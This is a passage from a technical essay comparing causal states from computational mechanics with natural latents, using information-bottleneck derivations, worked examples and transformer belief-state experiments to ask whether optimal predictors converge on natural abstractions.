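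Because the causal state is an exact mediator, it still determines Λ to within 2ε_red bits. But Λ leaves at least χ − 2ε_red bits of the causal state unknown. An approximate natural latent is therefore nearly a function of the causal state, and that function can be very coarse.

### Causal states of a finite past

Real observers have finite records, which can make the exact causal states much more detailed. Consider again the coin that has either a 30% or a 70% chance of heads for ever. After n flips with h heads, the odds that it is the 70% coin are

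(7/3)^(2h − n) to 1

These odds and the forecasts differ for every value of h, so after 1,000 flips there are 1,001 causal states, one for each head count.

Given the coin, the head count has about 5.9 bits of entropy. The coin adds 1 bit, so the causal state has 6.9 bits. Nearly all of this detail is useless for prediction. For example, the probabilities of heads on the next flip after 300 heads and after 301 heads first differ at about the 147th decimal place.

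| Flips seen | Entropy of the causal state (bits) | Uncertainty about the coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.24 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 5.24 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.89 | almost 0 |
| Infinitely many | 1 | 0 |

The entropy grows by half a bit each time the record doubles in length, but it is only 1 bit for an infinite record. The coin's label has an entropy of 1 bit for any record length. After 1,000 flips, guessing the label from the majority outcome fails with probability below 10⁻³⁷, so the label is very nearly an exact natural latent between those flips and all later ones.

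These calculations assume that the observer knows the two possible biases. If the observer must also estimate the probabilities, the data may not support the exact states. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, point out that most processes have infinitely many causal states, while a finite record can justify only finitely many. With T observations, the noise in an estimate of predictive loss is about 1/√T, so there is no reason to add states to reduce the loss below that level.

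They test this on a source with two hidden states. From the first state, it always emits 0 and either stays or moves to the second. From the second, it either emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and returns to the first. A perfect forecaster has to count the 0s since the last 1, which takes infinitely many states. In simulations with equal probabilities for each choice, the number of states the data supported grew only in proportion to log T.

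### Lossy causal states

A lossy causal state merges pasts whose forecasts are similar but not identical, which reduces memory at a small cost in accuracy. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, do this with the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. Here the first variable is the past and the second is the future, so it is also known as the past–future information bottleneck. The method looks for the summary R that maximises

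I(R; future) − λ I(past; R)

The first term is the predictive information in R, and the second is the information R keeps about the past. λ is the minimum number of bits of prediction that an extra stored bit must add to be worth keeping.

The best assignment of pasts to summary states is usually probabilistic:

P(R = ρ | past) ∝ P(ρ) × 2^(−D/λ)

Here D is the relative entropy between the forecast from this past and the forecast from state ρ. It measures, in bits, the average evidence that data drawn from the first forecast provides against the second. A past therefore tends to be assigned to a state with a similar forecast. Each state's forecast is in turn an average of the forecasts from the pasts assigned to it, so the solution has to be found by iteration.

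Still and colleagues call this method optimal causal filtering. They prove that, as λ approaches zero, the method assigns each past with certainty to the state whose forecast matches its own, and these states are the causal states. At λ = 0 the score ignores memory, so every prescient rival scores as well as the causal states. When λ is positive, a prescient rival scores below them by λ times its extra memory. When the probabilities come from limited data, sampling error would make the model distinguish too many states, and a companion method, optimal causal estimation, corrects for this.

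In the perturbed coin at r = 0.49, a summary provides at most (1 − 2r)² = 0.0004 bits about the future for each bit it keeps about the past. If λ exceeds 0.0004, the best summary is a constant. The best summary is the full causal state only in the limit where λ, the penalty on memory, goes to zero.

The method belongs to predictive rate–distortion theory, which studies how much memory is needed to keep the loss of predictive accuracy below a given level. The usual algorithms group finite pasts by what they reveal about finite futures, and the number of sequences generally grows exponentially with their length. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) shows that the past can be replaced with the forward causal state, and the future with the reverse causal state, before compressing. For the Even Process, this replaces an unlimited set of sequences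 with a two-by-two table.

When there are infinitely many causal states, the forecaster needs a way to merge them. Marzen and Crutchfield's 2017 paper compares two methods. The first keeps only the last L symbols, and the second divides the space of probability distributions over the hidden states into small cells and records which cell contains the current distribution. For both, the number of states needed grows at most as a power of 1/d, where d is the predictive information lost. The exponent can be arbitrarily large for the first method, but for the second it is a fractal dimension that can't exceed the number of hidden states.

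### Approximate natural latents as lossy causal states

The bottleneck's objective is closely related to the errors that define an approximate natural latent. Suppose that R is a function of the past. Then the past determines it, and its other two errors are

redundancy: H(R | future) = H(R) − I(R; future)

mediation: I(past; future | R) = E − I(R; future)

Adding them gives a total error of

E − 2 × [I(R; future) − ½ H(R)]

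If R is a function of the past, then I(past; R) = H(R), so the expression in brackets is the bottleneck's objective with λ = ½. Therefore, if E is finite, the function of the past that comes closest to being a natural latent is the best lossy causal state when one bit of memory is weighted the same as half a bit of prediction.

The value of λ depends on how we weight the two errors. If we count the mediation error w times, the same calculation gives λ = 1/(1 + w). When w is very large, λ is close to zero and we get the causal state. When w is close to zero, λ is close to 1 and we get the largest redund, provided there are finitely many causal states. This derivation covers only deterministic assignments of pasts to states. At the same λ, the probabilistic version can give a noisy summary instead.

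One proposal for finding natural latents over any number of parts is to maximise the sum of the latent's mutual information with each part. For a latent that is a function of the observations X₁, …, X_n,

total redundancy error = n H(Λ) − Σ I(X_i; Λ)

mediation error = total correlation + H(Λ) − Σ I(X_i; Λ)

If we fix the entropy of Λ, raising the sum reduces both errors by the same amount, so the only trade-off between them comes from the choice of entropy. When the parts are the past and the future, and Λ is restricted to functions of the past, the sum is H(Λ) + I(Λ; future), so this is the same search as before.

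The entropy has to be fixed in advance because otherwise the complete observations, which contain all the information in every part, would maximize the sum. The search also returns a latent even when no good natural latent exists. For the three bits with an even sum, a 1-bit latent can do no better than copy one of the bits, which leaves 2 bits of redundancy error and 1 bit of mediation error.

### Which information compression discards first

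If a forecaster has too little memory for the whole causal state, does it discard the information that the future can't confirm before the information that it can? For exact redunds of past and future, the bottleneck gives a clear answer. Let U be the largest redund, and add it to any summary R. Both past and future determine U, so adding it increases the predictive information and the memory by the same amount, H(U|R). The objective therefore changes by

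(1 − λ) H(U|R)

This is never negative when λ is below 1, so at least one best summary includes U, and any summary that lacks part of U can be improved.

The mixture of the Golden Mean Process and its mirror image shows this order, with compression discarding the phase before the label. The label provides 1 bit of prediction for 1 bit of memory, while the phase provides only 0.252 bits of prediction for 0.918 bits of memory. If each past must be assigned to one definite state, the best summary keeps both when λ is below 0.252/0.918 = 0.27, and only the label when λ is between 0.27 and 1.

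The order can reverse if the forecaster looks only a short way ahead. Suppose each entry in the wet/dry log also records one toss of the 30% or 70% coin, and the same coin is used every time. With an infinite past, the causal state has 1 bit for today's weather and 1 bit for which coin is used. The table shows how much information each bit gives about the next few days.

| Days forecast | Value of today's weather (bits) | Value of the coin's label (bits) |
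|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

A forecaster who can keep only one of these facts should keep today's weather when forecasting up to six days ahead, and the label from seven days on. At the shorter range, compression therefore discards the label, which any long stretch of weather would reveal, and keeps today's weather, which soon becomes irrelevant.

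Even with an unlimited future, the bottleneck gives no extra weight to lasting facts. In the Even Process, the future reveals the phase exactly, so a bit of memory about the phase adds as much predictive information as a bit about a permanent label, even though the phase would be almost unrecoverable after a gap of a few symbols. When everything in the causal state is redundant, compression has to discard redundant information. In Still and colleagues' example, the repeating pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, the phase takes two bits. Their best two-state model keeps one bit and loses exactly one bit of predictive information.

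### Small changes in the probabilities

The translation theorem of Wentworth and Lorell assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to what they observe. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample when their probabilities differ slightly. A random string of a million bits, X₁, enters a channel, and another string, X₂, comes out. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input perfectly, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being random and unrelated to the input. Bob's probabilities are reversed.

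X₁ is a natural latent for Alice and a constant is a natural latent for Bob, each to within about a billionth of a bit. Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, yet the relative entropy between Alice's and Bob's distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. By making the strings longer and the small probability smaller, we can make both approximation errors as small as we like, while the difference in information content between the latents grows exponentially faster than the relative entropy.

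The causal-state construction, by contrast, gives Alice and Bob the same states. It groups values of X₁ only when they give exactly the same forecast for X₂. Bob also thinks that each input makes an identical output very slightly more likely, so every input gives a different forecast. Both observers therefore need to store all million bits, even though Bob thinks the connection between X₁ and X₂ almost certainly doesn't exist.

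Some readers of the counterexample doubted that this sensitivity is a defect. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how researchers model the brain, so a 50-bit update may reasonably change someone's concepts. One reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis about the channel and assign each hypothesis a probability. This seems to describe Alice and Bob better, since they disagree about which kind of channel they have but agree on how each kind works.

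Another response is to choose the latent more carefully. Redrawing each variable from its distribution given the others produces latents for Alice and Bob that still differ by about a million bits in content. But what each value of the latent implies about the strings differs between them by at most about 100 bits on average. A similar bound holds for any two distributions, although it gets worse as the number of variables grows, and the article calls it "mediocre".

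*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* gives a more positive result. If a latent is approximately natural over a weighted mixture of models, whatever the weights, it is approximately natural over each model separately. In the article's example, the models describe share prices. If one of them produces random prices, market conditions can't remain a natural latent when that model gets most of the weight. Alice's and Bob's latents don't meet the condition, because neither works for both kinds of channel. In a discussion of their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they still have no general guarantee for observers who agree only approximately.

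### Noisy latents and the resampling argument

The comparison with causal states would be incomplete if a stochastic latent could be nearly natural when every deterministic latent had large errors.

The failed August 2025 proof meant to rule this out began with a claim known as "resampling conserves redundancy". *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* takes a noisy latent and redraws its value using only X₂. The new latent adds nothing to what X₂ reveals about X₁, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. If the other errors grew by at most a fixed factor, one could then merge values of an improved latent until it became deterministic.

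The claim about resampling is false. Its proof approximated relative entropy with a quadratic formula that is accurate only when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1. The proof made both probabilities small, but this doesn't bring their ratio closer to 1. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they found this flaw. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that resampling can increase the error by an arbitrarily large factor.

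The counterexamples refuted the step but not the conclusion. In Harwood and Gillen's searches over pairs of binary variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best noisy one. For variables with three values, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79.

They hoped to prove the conclusion by showing that every noisy latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). A reader gave a counterexample in which X and Y are random strings of 2k bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but all three quantities equal k bits.

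The computer-checked proof of August 2026 established the conclusion by a different method. In the discussion of *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a contributor reports extending it to any number of parts, for both weak and strong redundancy, with a bound that depends on the number of parts. Another computer-checked result shows that the fixed multiple can't be smaller than 1.948. The proof shows that a good deterministic latent exists but doesn't give a practical way to construct it.

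The theorem concerns the total error, and a stricter version that controls mediation separately is false. In the wet/dry log, consider a noisy latent that reveals today's weather with probability 1/10 and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.478 bits and its redundancy error is 0.047 bits. A constant mediates less well, with an error of 0.531 bits. Every non-constant function of today's and tomorrow's weather has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, ten times that of the noisy latent. If the latent revealed the weather with probability 1/1000, the ratio would be a thousand.

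## Do optimal predictors converge on natural abstractions?

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different minds in the same world will arrive at much the same concepts. In AXRP's *15* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three parts. First, many kinds of agents under selection pressure "will converge to similar abstractions or roughly the same abstractions". Second, these are mostly the abstractions humans use. Third, they mostly come from information that is relevant at a distance, since little of what happens in one small region affects regions far away.

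*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, summarises it differently, describing abstractions as "relatively low-dimensional summaries which capture information relevant for prediction". A causal state contains exactly the information relevant for prediction, whereas a natural latent contains something closer to the information relevant at a distance. In the wet/dry log, today's weather is all that a forecaster needs, but it provides almost no information about the weather a month from now. An argument from prediction to natural latents therefore has to connect the two.

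### The argument from optimal prediction

Such an argument might run as follows:

1. An optimal predictor keeps all the information in the past that bears on the future.
2. Limited memory makes it discard everything else.
3. What remains is the same for every such predictor.
4. What remains is a natural abstraction.

It may seem that a machine that only ever predicts the next symbol could ignore anything that matters only later. A short derivation shows that it can't, if it carries its memory forward and updates it from each new symbol. Suppose that two pasts u and v leave the machine in the same memory state. After any further run of symbols w, its memory is again the same in both cases, so it makes the same forecast. If its forecasts are always optimal, then

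P(next symbol | u, then w) = P(next symbol | v, then w)

for every w that can occur. Multiplying these probabilities one symbol at a time gives every stretch of the future the same probability after u as after v. The two pasts therefore belong to the same causal state, and the machine's memory determines that state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the same reason informally: a distinction that doesn't affect the next symbol may affect a later one. They add that the implication is "much less obvious" for transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, which can reread the earlier text at every step. Such a machine could predict the pattern 1, 1, 0 without carrying anything over from one step to the next.

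Limited memory leads a forecaster to the causal state only if it has just enough memory to hold that state. A forecaster with more memory needn't discard useless detail. One with less must give up some accuracy, and what it gives up depends on how far ahead it forecasts. Wentworth also points out in the AXRP interview that an optimal system could encrypt its input and decrypt only at the output, so that everything in between looks like noise. Encryption with a fixed key only renames the causal states, so this is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, but it shows that the theorem guarantees little about what an observer would recognise inside the system.

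Minimal states are the same for everyone who has the same observations, the same division into past and future, and the same prediction task. But an agent that acts on its surroundings can face several tasks at once. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan et al., 2026) distinguishes three, each of which groups histories differently: predicting observations from actions, predicting actions from observations, and predicting the sequence of actions and observations that the agent and its environment actually produce.

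In their example, an environment has a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, another holds it fixed, and the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit after each action. Predicting what would happen under any sequence of actions requires infinitely many causal states, because a long enough series of holds can make the odds on the bit arbitrarily extreme. But this agent never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it. It gets at most three readings of each value of the bit, so the difference between the number of 1s and 0s has at most seven values. Finitely many causal states are therefore enough to predict the joint behavior of the agent and the environment. An optimal model of the environment and an optimal model of this agent's interaction with it can thus have very different states, even though both come from the same history of actions and readings.

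Even when these conditions hold, the last step of the argument fails without redundancy. Every optimal forecaster of the wet/dry log must encode today's weather, so the forecasters converge on it. But today's weather is not a natural latent here, because someone who sees only the future remains 0.47 bits uncertain about it.

The predictors sort pasts in the same way, so they share the distinction between wet and dry days, and one could call that distinction, rather than the weather on a particular day, their shared concept. But by that standard, exact forecasters of a coin whose chance of heads is either 30% or 70% share 1,001 concepts after 1,000 flips, one for each head count, even where neighbouring counts give practically identical forecasts. If we call every state on which optimal predictors agree a natural abstraction, the last step becomes true by definition and no longer supports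 the claim about information at a distance.

### What every optimal predictor must retain

A weaker conclusion still holds for any variable Λ that is a redund over a stretch B of the past and a stretch C of the future, meaning that B and C each determine it: every optimal predictor's memory also determines Λ. This follows from a property of causal states and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines every redund.

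1. The causal state S makes the whole past independent of the whole future. B and C are parts of them, so I(B;C|S) = 0, and S is a mediator between B and C.
2. A mediator determines every redund, so H(Λ|S) ≤ H(Λ|B) + H(Λ|C). In the exact case, the right side is zero and Λ is a function of S.
3. An optimal predictor's memory R determines S. Knowing R is therefore at least as informative about Λ as knowing S, and H(Λ|R) ≤ H(Λ|S).

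The result also covers predictors that are only nearly optimal. Let R depend on the past alone, apart from any private randomness, and let d be the information about C that R loses:

d = I(past;C) − I(R;C)

Since R can learn about C only through the past, d also equals I(past;C|R), which is at least I(B;C|R). The mediation error of R is thus at most d, and the same theorem gives

H(Λ|R) ≤ d + H(Λ|B) + H(Λ|C)

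The coin in the earlier example has a fixed chance of heads, either 30% or 70%. A hundred flips leave only 0.00006 bits of uncertainty about which chance it has. If a forecaster's memory holds 0.1 bits less information about the next hundred flips than the full past does, the memory leaves at most about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the coin's chance of heads.

This result applies to two observers even if their instruments differ. Suppose Alice logs only the air pressure at a station, while Bob logs both pressure and humidity. Bob's causal state must also contain whatever helps to predict humidity, so it generally differs from Alice's. But each of them can infer the altitude from any long stretch of their own log, past or future, so the altitude is a function of both causal states. Wentworth and Lorell similarly require their two observers to agree only about the observations they share,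 and allow each observer's model to include other observations. Shared redunds are therefore a more robust basis for convergence than shared causal states.

An optimal predictor's memory may contain a redund without storing it as a separate variable. In the mixture of the Golden Mean Process and its mirror image, the causal state consists of a lasting label and a passing phase. A machine could store them as two bits, one that gives the phase and one that says whether the label and the phase match. The first bit gives no information about the label. The second leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about it, because one phase is twice as common as the other. Together they determine the label, but nothing in the memory identifies the label as the lasting part.

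A predictor also doesn't have to keep everything that is redundant somewhere. In the earlier example of a log that names the observer on duty, two observers swap with probability 0.001 a day. Every entry from one week thirty years ago probably has the same name, so that name is an approximate redund over the days of that week. A forecaster who knows who is on duty today doesn't need that name, though a historian would keep it. The containment result covers only facts that can be recovered on both sides of the present.

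### The case for convergence and the 2023 critique

Wentworth and Lorell base their case for convergence mainly on observation. People can communicate, and babies learn words from a handful of examples. Neural networks seem to contain representations of concepts that humans recognise. Researchers have also grafted parts of one network onto another and merged separate networks with some success, which suggests that their internal representations are similar. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence largely happens by default.

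In the AXRP interview, Wentworth explains why word learning is surprising. If there are about 2^1,000,000 possible images, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and everything else. Finding the right one by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have some idea of which groupings are likely to have names.

Learning a word from one example is better evidence for redundancy than for causal states. A child can do this only if the example is enough to identify what the word refers to. If almost any other example would have worked as well, the word's referent can be recovered from each of many separate parts of the child's experience. The success of grafting and merging is less specific evidence, because two networks that had converged on the same causal states would also be similar inside, whether or not those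 states were redundant.

Wentworth expects optimality to explain only part of the convergence. He expects the rest to come from selection favouring solutions that still work when their parameters or the data change a little. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, mentions a finding that may be related. Neural networks can memorise random images with random labels, but they take longer to do this than to learn from real images.

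In a 2023 critique of the natural abstractions theory, Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the claim that most cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that these abstractions are functions of redundant information. They find the evidence from neural networks mixed. Different image networks often develop similar circuits, but separate training runs of one language model generalised differently, and networks trained on the same algebra problems learned different solutions.

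Information theory ignores the computation needed to extract information. A one-way function, of the kind used in cryptography, is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even when its output contains all the information in its input. Two agents could therefore have natural latents that are functions of each other while neither could understand the other. Wentworth accepted this point. It applies equally to causal states, which are unique only up to a renaming of their values, and that renaming can be arbitrarily complicated.

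Another objection is that whether a latent is natural depends on how the system is divided into parts. Suppose that two particles are either both to the left of a post or both to its right, and that their positions are otherwise independent. Either position reveals the side, so the side is a natural latent. Physicists could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. This description contains the same information, but the side is no longer redundant because it cannot be inferred from the distance.

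Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, and that this gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts. His critics doubted this because the centre of mass seems a reasonable variable. Causal states depend less on how the world is divided. They need only the division between past and future, which time provides, and any reversible recoding of the past leaves them unchanged as long as it doesn't mix the past with the future. A natural latent over many parts depends on every boundary between them, and the choice of boundaries can matter a lot. In an example from the AXRP interview, an antenna beams a television programme in one direction, so every patch of air in the beam carries the programme and the air elsewhere doesn't.

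Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the theorems available at the time described infinite distances, while most useful concepts apply over limited ones. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth also agreed with this objection. Later versions of the theory allow for errors, and an approximate natural latent can exist over a limited range of distances. These versions answer part of the objection, but they don't determine which range a given agent will care about.

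### Selection theorems

Wentworth calls a result a "selection theorem" if it derives a system's internal structure from the pressures that shaped it. A theorem showing that selected systems use natural latents would fill the gap in the argument from prediction, but the closest recent results support causal states instead.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers agents that see only part of their environment and bet on what will happen. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and an event that may or may not follow. The agent bets for or against the event, and its regret is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If the event has probability p, the margin is m = |p − 1/2|, and an agent that makes the worse bet with probability w has

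regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

An agent with low regret must therefore almost always bet correctly when the margin is large. In the wet/dry log, a bet on tomorrow's weather has a margin of 0.4, so the factor multiplying w is 0.89. An agent with an average regret of 1% on such bets chooses the worse option only about 1.1% of the time.

The same reasoning shows that an agent must remember enough to distinguish histories that call for opposite bets. If two such histories end with the same observation and the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way after both, so it does badly after at least one of them. In the repeating pattern 1, 1, 0, for example, a past that ends in 0, 1 is followed by a 1, while a past that ends in 1, 1 is followed by a 0. Both pasts end in the same symbol, and an agent that has the same memory after both has an average regret of at least 1/2 on that bet.

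An agent can bet correctly without knowing the probabilities, since the best bet is the same at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi proves that the probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices if it must also choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

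Corollary 5 is the result about convergence. It fixes a margin γ and describes each history by a profile that lists, for every test, whether the event is likely by at least that margin, unlikely by at least that margin, or neither. It then assumes three things about two agents:

- Both can reach an average regret as close to zero as we like, on the same distribution of tests and histories.
- Neither agent's memory separates histories that have the same profile.
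- Whenever two histories have different profiles, there is a positive chance of drawing a test that calls for opposite bets on them, each by at least the margin γ.

Under these assumptions, each agent's memory is a function of the other's, so the two differ only in how they label their states.

These assumptions don't require a state to be recoverable from separate parts, and agents can converge without this property. Suppose each day in a log has the same weather as two days earlier with probability 0.9. An agent must remember yesterday's weather as well as today's, because the best bet on tomorrow's weather is that it will match yesterday's. With γ = 0.3 and tests on the next two days, the profiles distinguish the same four classes of pasts as the causal states do. But someone who sees the whole future is still 0.47 bits uncertain about yesterday's weather, and just as uncertain about today's,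 so the agents' shared memory is not a natural latent.

The assumptions are also strong. If each day matched the weather two days earlier only 51% of the time, yesterday's weather could change the probability of any future event by at most 0.02. No test would require opposite bets with a margin above 0.01, but the causal state would still include a full bit for yesterday's weather. The low-regret condition and the memory limit can also conflict, because low regret requires the right bet even when the margin is smaller than γ, and the memory limit rules out any distinction that matters only for such bets. So the corollary applies only where tests with large margins separate all the histories that need different bets.

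Nayebi suggests that results like these help explain why brains and artificial networks often develop similar representations, and they do, provided the systems face similar tests. The states the systems agree on are coarse versions of causal states. By the containment result, those states include a redund when they retain enough predictive information about a stretch that reveals the redund. The theorem doesn't separate the redund from everything else the agents need for their bets.

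### Belief states inside trained networks

Experiments on transformers have tested a related prediction. If a hidden Markov model generated the data, an optimal predictor can summarise the past by a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far. With three hidden states, we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle, and for some processes the points form a fractal. If a network tracks belief states, the same shape should appear in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input.

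In this approach, researchers choose the process, calculate its belief states exactly, and then look for those states in the network. As *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) explains, they don't try to infer an unknown world model from the network's behaviour.

Shai and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on two such processes. In the first, called Mess3, each of three hidden states persists to the next step with probability 0.9 and favours one of three symbols. At each position in a sequence, a transformer keeps a list of numbers (here 64) called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. The researchers fitted a linear map from these numbers to the correct belief states, and the fractal appeared in the result. It became clearer during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the belief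 states to different inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

The other process produces bits in blocks of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. A reader who starts at an unknown position can pass through 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The network still distinguished these states, though the researchers could read them only from all its layers together. Differences in next-bit forecasts accounted for 31% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations. So a network trained only to predict the next bit had kept information about the more distant future, as the derivation for machines that carry their memory forward would suggest.

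In the process with blocks of three bits, an infinite past determines the position in the block and any bits needed to complete it, which gives five causal states with an entropy of 2.25 bits. No two arrows with the same symbol enter the same state, so the crypticity is zero and the causal state is an exact natural latent of past and future. In Mess3, any run of symbols can follow any other, so only a constant can be determined exactly from both the past and the future. Since past and future are dependent, Mess3 has no exact natural latent. The transformers represented belief states for both processes, which is good evidence that they learned what prediction requires, but they didn't need redundancy to do so.

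Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a transformer with a single layer calculates beliefs about Mess3. Bayesian updating works through the symbols in order, whereas the attention step of a transformer combines them all at once. After that step, the researchers found a different fractal. It matched a formula that starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol:

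P(state now) + Σ [P(state now | symbol at time s) − P(state now)]

The next part of the layer reshaped this fractal into the correct one. The weight on a symbol n steps back was about (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving from one hidden state to a particular other one. When x exceeds 1/3, this weight alternates between positive and negative. A single attention head, the unit that does the combining, can't produce negative weights, and the researchers found that networks needed two heads in this case.

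Networks that end with the same belief states may therefore calculate different intermediate quantities, depending on how they are built. The weights also show that Mess3 is far from satisfying redundancy. At x = 0.15, a symbol ten steps back has a weight of only 0.0025, so distant parts of the sequence carry almost no information about the present state.

The main successor to these experiments, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested six ordinary open language models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The researchers designed 30 of these generators for the study, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The language models' forecasts improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. The researchers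 fitted linear maps from activations to belief states on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested them on the other 4,000. At the best layer, the maps explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the correct belief states. Maps fitted to shuffled or random belief states explained almost none.

The researchers also changed the activations in the directions the maps had identified. Some of these changes left the forecasts about as accurate as before, but substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. The models therefore seem to use this information, not merely contain it. The result is limited because the researchers chose generators that the models could predict well, and because the models' forecasts were some way short of optimal. They were only about as good as those of a predictor that uses the last few letters, typically three to five. On several generators, the smallest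 model did no better than a predictor that uses one letter.

The evidence is weaker for text that looks natural. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a network trained on documents in which a hidden variable moved among eight states. The best layer explained 49% of the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs. The most probable state according to that layer was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

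*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a language model that was not trained on a known process, and searches its activations for groups of features that might encode beliefs. A group can look like a set of beliefs merely because its features cover different regions of some other variable. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and a test that involved altering the activations.

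### What a test of redundancy would measure

Shai, Piotrowski, Balcells and their colleagues all compared a network's activations with the belief state given all the input so far. None tested whether a variable inside the network could be recovered from separate parts of the text, and no such test of belief states seems to have been published. In reply to the 2023 critique, Wentworth mentioned simple checks he had run on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, but these concerned information at a distance, not redundancy.

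To test whether a network has learned a natural latent, a researcher could choose a variable Λ that can be read from the network's activations and two stretches of text, B and C, with a gap between them. If Λ is approximately a natural latent over B and C, the redundancy errors, H(Λ|B) and H(Λ|C), and the mediation error, I(B;C|Λ), should all be small compared with I(B;C). Repeating the test with wider gaps would separate lasting variables from short-lived ones.

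The process with blocks of three bits is a good first case because the answers are known. With no gap, the past and the future share all 2.25 bits of the causal state. If one bit is missing between them, they share only the position in the block, which is 1.58 bits. A network that predicts well needs both the position and the rest of the causal state. The test would show whether the network stores the position so that one map can read it from either stretch, or mixes it with bits that stop helping prediction almost at once.

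Language models offer a more realistic case. Shai and colleagues suggest treating the users whose writing appears in the training data as components of a non-ergodic process. A model must then infer who is writing and what state that writer is in. Balcells and colleagues likewise describe inferring both which generator produced the letters and its current hidden state. They looked for the hidden state, but the generator's identity is the better candidate for a natural latent because any long enough stretch of the prompt should reveal it. One could give a model two separate stretches from the same prompt, estimate the generator from its activations on each, and check whether the estimates agree.

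A better way to distinguish the two theories would be to train one network to predict the Random Insertion Process forwards and another to predict it backwards. If both learned their minimal states, neither network's state would determine the other's, but both would determine whether a closing 1 comes next. Comparing two networks that both predict the same text forwards wouldn't distinguish the theories, because optimal forward predictors share the whole causal state whether or not it is redundant.
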